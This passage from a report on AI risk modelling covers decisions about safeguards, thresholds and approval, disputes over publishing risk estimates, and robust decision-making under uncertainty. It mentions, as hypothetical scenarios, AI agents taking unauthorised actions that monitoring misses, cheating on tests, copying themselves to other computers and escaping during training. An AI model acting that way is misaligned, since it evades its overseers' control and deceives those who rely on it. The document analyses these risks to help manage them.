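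Operating experience can't establish this for AI. If unlisted catastrophes happened at that rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 10,000 years of operation, so an analyst would need about that many years without one to be reasonably confident that the rate was lower. The world's nuclear reactors have together run for longer than that, but companies replace AI models within a year or two. Running 10,000 copies of a model for one year wouldn't be equivalent, because the copies share the same weaknesses.

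### Four decisions and the evidence each needs

A risk model that is too incomplete to use for approving a system may still be good enough for other decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes this point about thresholds and safeguards, and the same point applies to the four decisions in this table.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Can an incomplete list of scenarios be enough? |
|---|---|---|
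| Choosing among safeguards | A ranking that stays the same when uncertain figures change | Often |
| Directing research and monitoring | The steps that affect the result most | Often |
| Setting a risk threshold | A defensible upper bound | No |
| Approving a system | An upper bound for that system, and good coverage of the scenarios it could cause | No |

Companies can use scenarios to choose among safeguards. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the AI models it covers. To decide whether this is worth paying for, the company needs to know whether spending the same money elsewhere would prevent more harm. It can compare safeguards without knowing the total risk, and the comparison is stronger if different risk models rank them in the same order.

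Missing scenarios can still reverse a ranking of safeguards, but an analyst can calculate how much damage they would have to cause. Suppose the listed scenarios cause $40 million of expected damage a year. A filter for known attacks would prevent half of it, or $20 million. Limiting the tools that agents can use would prevent only 30%, or $12 million, but would also prevent 60% of the damage from unlisted scenarios, which the filter would not reduce. A company should therefore choose the tool limits if it expects unlisted scenarios to cause more than about $13 million of damage a year, a third of the listed damage.

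**Directing research and monitoring.** The step that contributes most to the total isn't always the one to study first. In the agent example, undetected actions account for 79% of the disruptions to critical services. Suppose the company thinks monitoring could miss 10% to 30% of actions, which would put the total between 0.019 and 0.042 a year. It also thinks containment after detection could fail 1% to 10% of the time, which would put the total between 0.027 and 0.056. The second range is wider, so the company would learn more from containment drills, even though undetected actions cause most of the disruptions. There is little reason to spend money measuring a figure that barely changes the total across its plausible range.

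A regulator may want to translate the level of risk it will tolerate into a test score at which extra safeguards begin. Suppose it will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack. Analysts estimate that a model scoring 40% on a hacking test creates a 0.3% chance, but they can't rule out 1%. For a model scoring 60%, their best estimate is 1%, and they can't rule out 5%. The regulator would set the threshold at 60% if it used the best estimates and at 40% if it used the upper estimates, which make more sense when mistakes can't be reversed.

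OpenAI is similarly cautious about capabilities. It treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. But this caution doesn't provide an upper bound on harm, which also depends on attackers and defences. Risk modelling also can't determine whether 1% is the right level to tolerate, a choice Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers.

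Approval applies to one system with particular tools, users and safeguards. An agent that is safe without payment tools, for example, may not be safe with them. To approve a system, a regulator needs an upper bound on its risk and a reason to believe that the scenarios cover how people will use it.

Since nobody can supply a reliable upper bound for AI catastrophes yet, regulators might look for evidence that doesn't depend on one. Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For AI, such a guarantee would mean proving that a system can't do something, and developers don't understand the internal workings of their models well enough to prove that. They can give somewhat stronger assurances about what surrounds the model, such as a network with no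 physical connection to the internet.

### The dispute over publishing numbers

Touzet and colleagues describe one possible arrangement, in which regulators require risk models from developers, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would work only if developers put numbers on their risks. Unlike a rating such as "moderate", an explicit estimate also lets an outsider find an input that seems wrong, recalculate the total, and compare the risk with those from other technologies.

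Critics worry that numbers make guesses look like measurements. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands instead of exact probabilities for this reason, and many of the workshop's participants thought detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy. The Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty even though it had a large team and far better data than AI forecasters have.

A company can also easily adjust its numbers to meet a limit. Suppose the company with AI agents has to stay below 0.05 disruptions a year, and its honest estimate is 0.0608. If it lowers the rate of unauthorised actions, the chances that containment fails and the chance of reaching a critical service by a tenth each, the total falls to 0.0443, which is below the limit. Each change is well within the uncertainty, so an auditor would struggle to show that any of them was wrong. The risk of such adjustments is greatest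 when a company knows the limit before it chooses its inputs.

Outsiders can't always check the numbers a company publishes. OpenAI has released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and proposes using perplexity together with other tests to set shared capability limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories. The figures also measure only capability, which is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe.

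The critics' objections are strongest against using a single total to decide whether a product passes. They are weaker against publishing the inputs, the ranges and the effect of each safeguard, which outsiders need to detect overconfidence or tuning (adjusting inputs to get the desired total). Verbal ratings are also open to tuning, since a company can change "high" to "moderate" more easily than it can change six published figures. Regulators could make tuning harder by having someone other than the developer set the uncertain inputs, and by recording them before anyone calculates the total.

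Some details should stay private, because criminals could use a published attack tree to find the easiest step. The European Code lets companies remove material from their public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail.

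### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who can't agree on probabilities may still agree on what to do. They can look for a measure that does reasonably well in all the scenarios they take seriously, rather than the one that does best in the most likely scenario. Analysts call this robust decision-making.

OpenAI decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This restriction helps whether an agent is trying to cheat on a test, as in the Hugging Face attack, or to copy itself to another computer, so OpenAI doesn't have to know which is more likely. But it does nothing about criminals who misuse a model after its release, so a company with a limited budget still has to choose which risks to address.

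The next table uses invented numbers. Each option costs the same, and each figure is the damage, in millions of dollars, that would remain with that option if the given scenario happened.

| Option | Agents escape during training | Criminals misuse the released model | Most the company could regret its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend everything on isolating training | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Spend everything on filters for users | 100 | 20 | 80 |
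| Split the money | 45 | 45 | 25 |

Regret is the extra damage compared with the best option for the scenario that happens. Splitting the money isn't the best choice in either scenario, but its largest regret is 25, compared with 80 for the others. Splitting does well here because the first half of the money spent on each safeguard achieves more than the second half.

The decision still depends on probabilities, but rough ones are enough. If exactly one of the two scenarios will happen, splitting the money gives the lowest expected damage as long as the chance of misuse is between about 31% and 69%. Two experts who put that chance at 35% and 65% should both split the money, even though they disagree a lot about which scenario is more likely.

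The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on which scenarios go into the table. Someone could add a far-fetched scenario with a trillion dollars of damage that only one option prevents, and that option would have the smallest worst-case regret, however unlikely the scenario was. People using the method have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.
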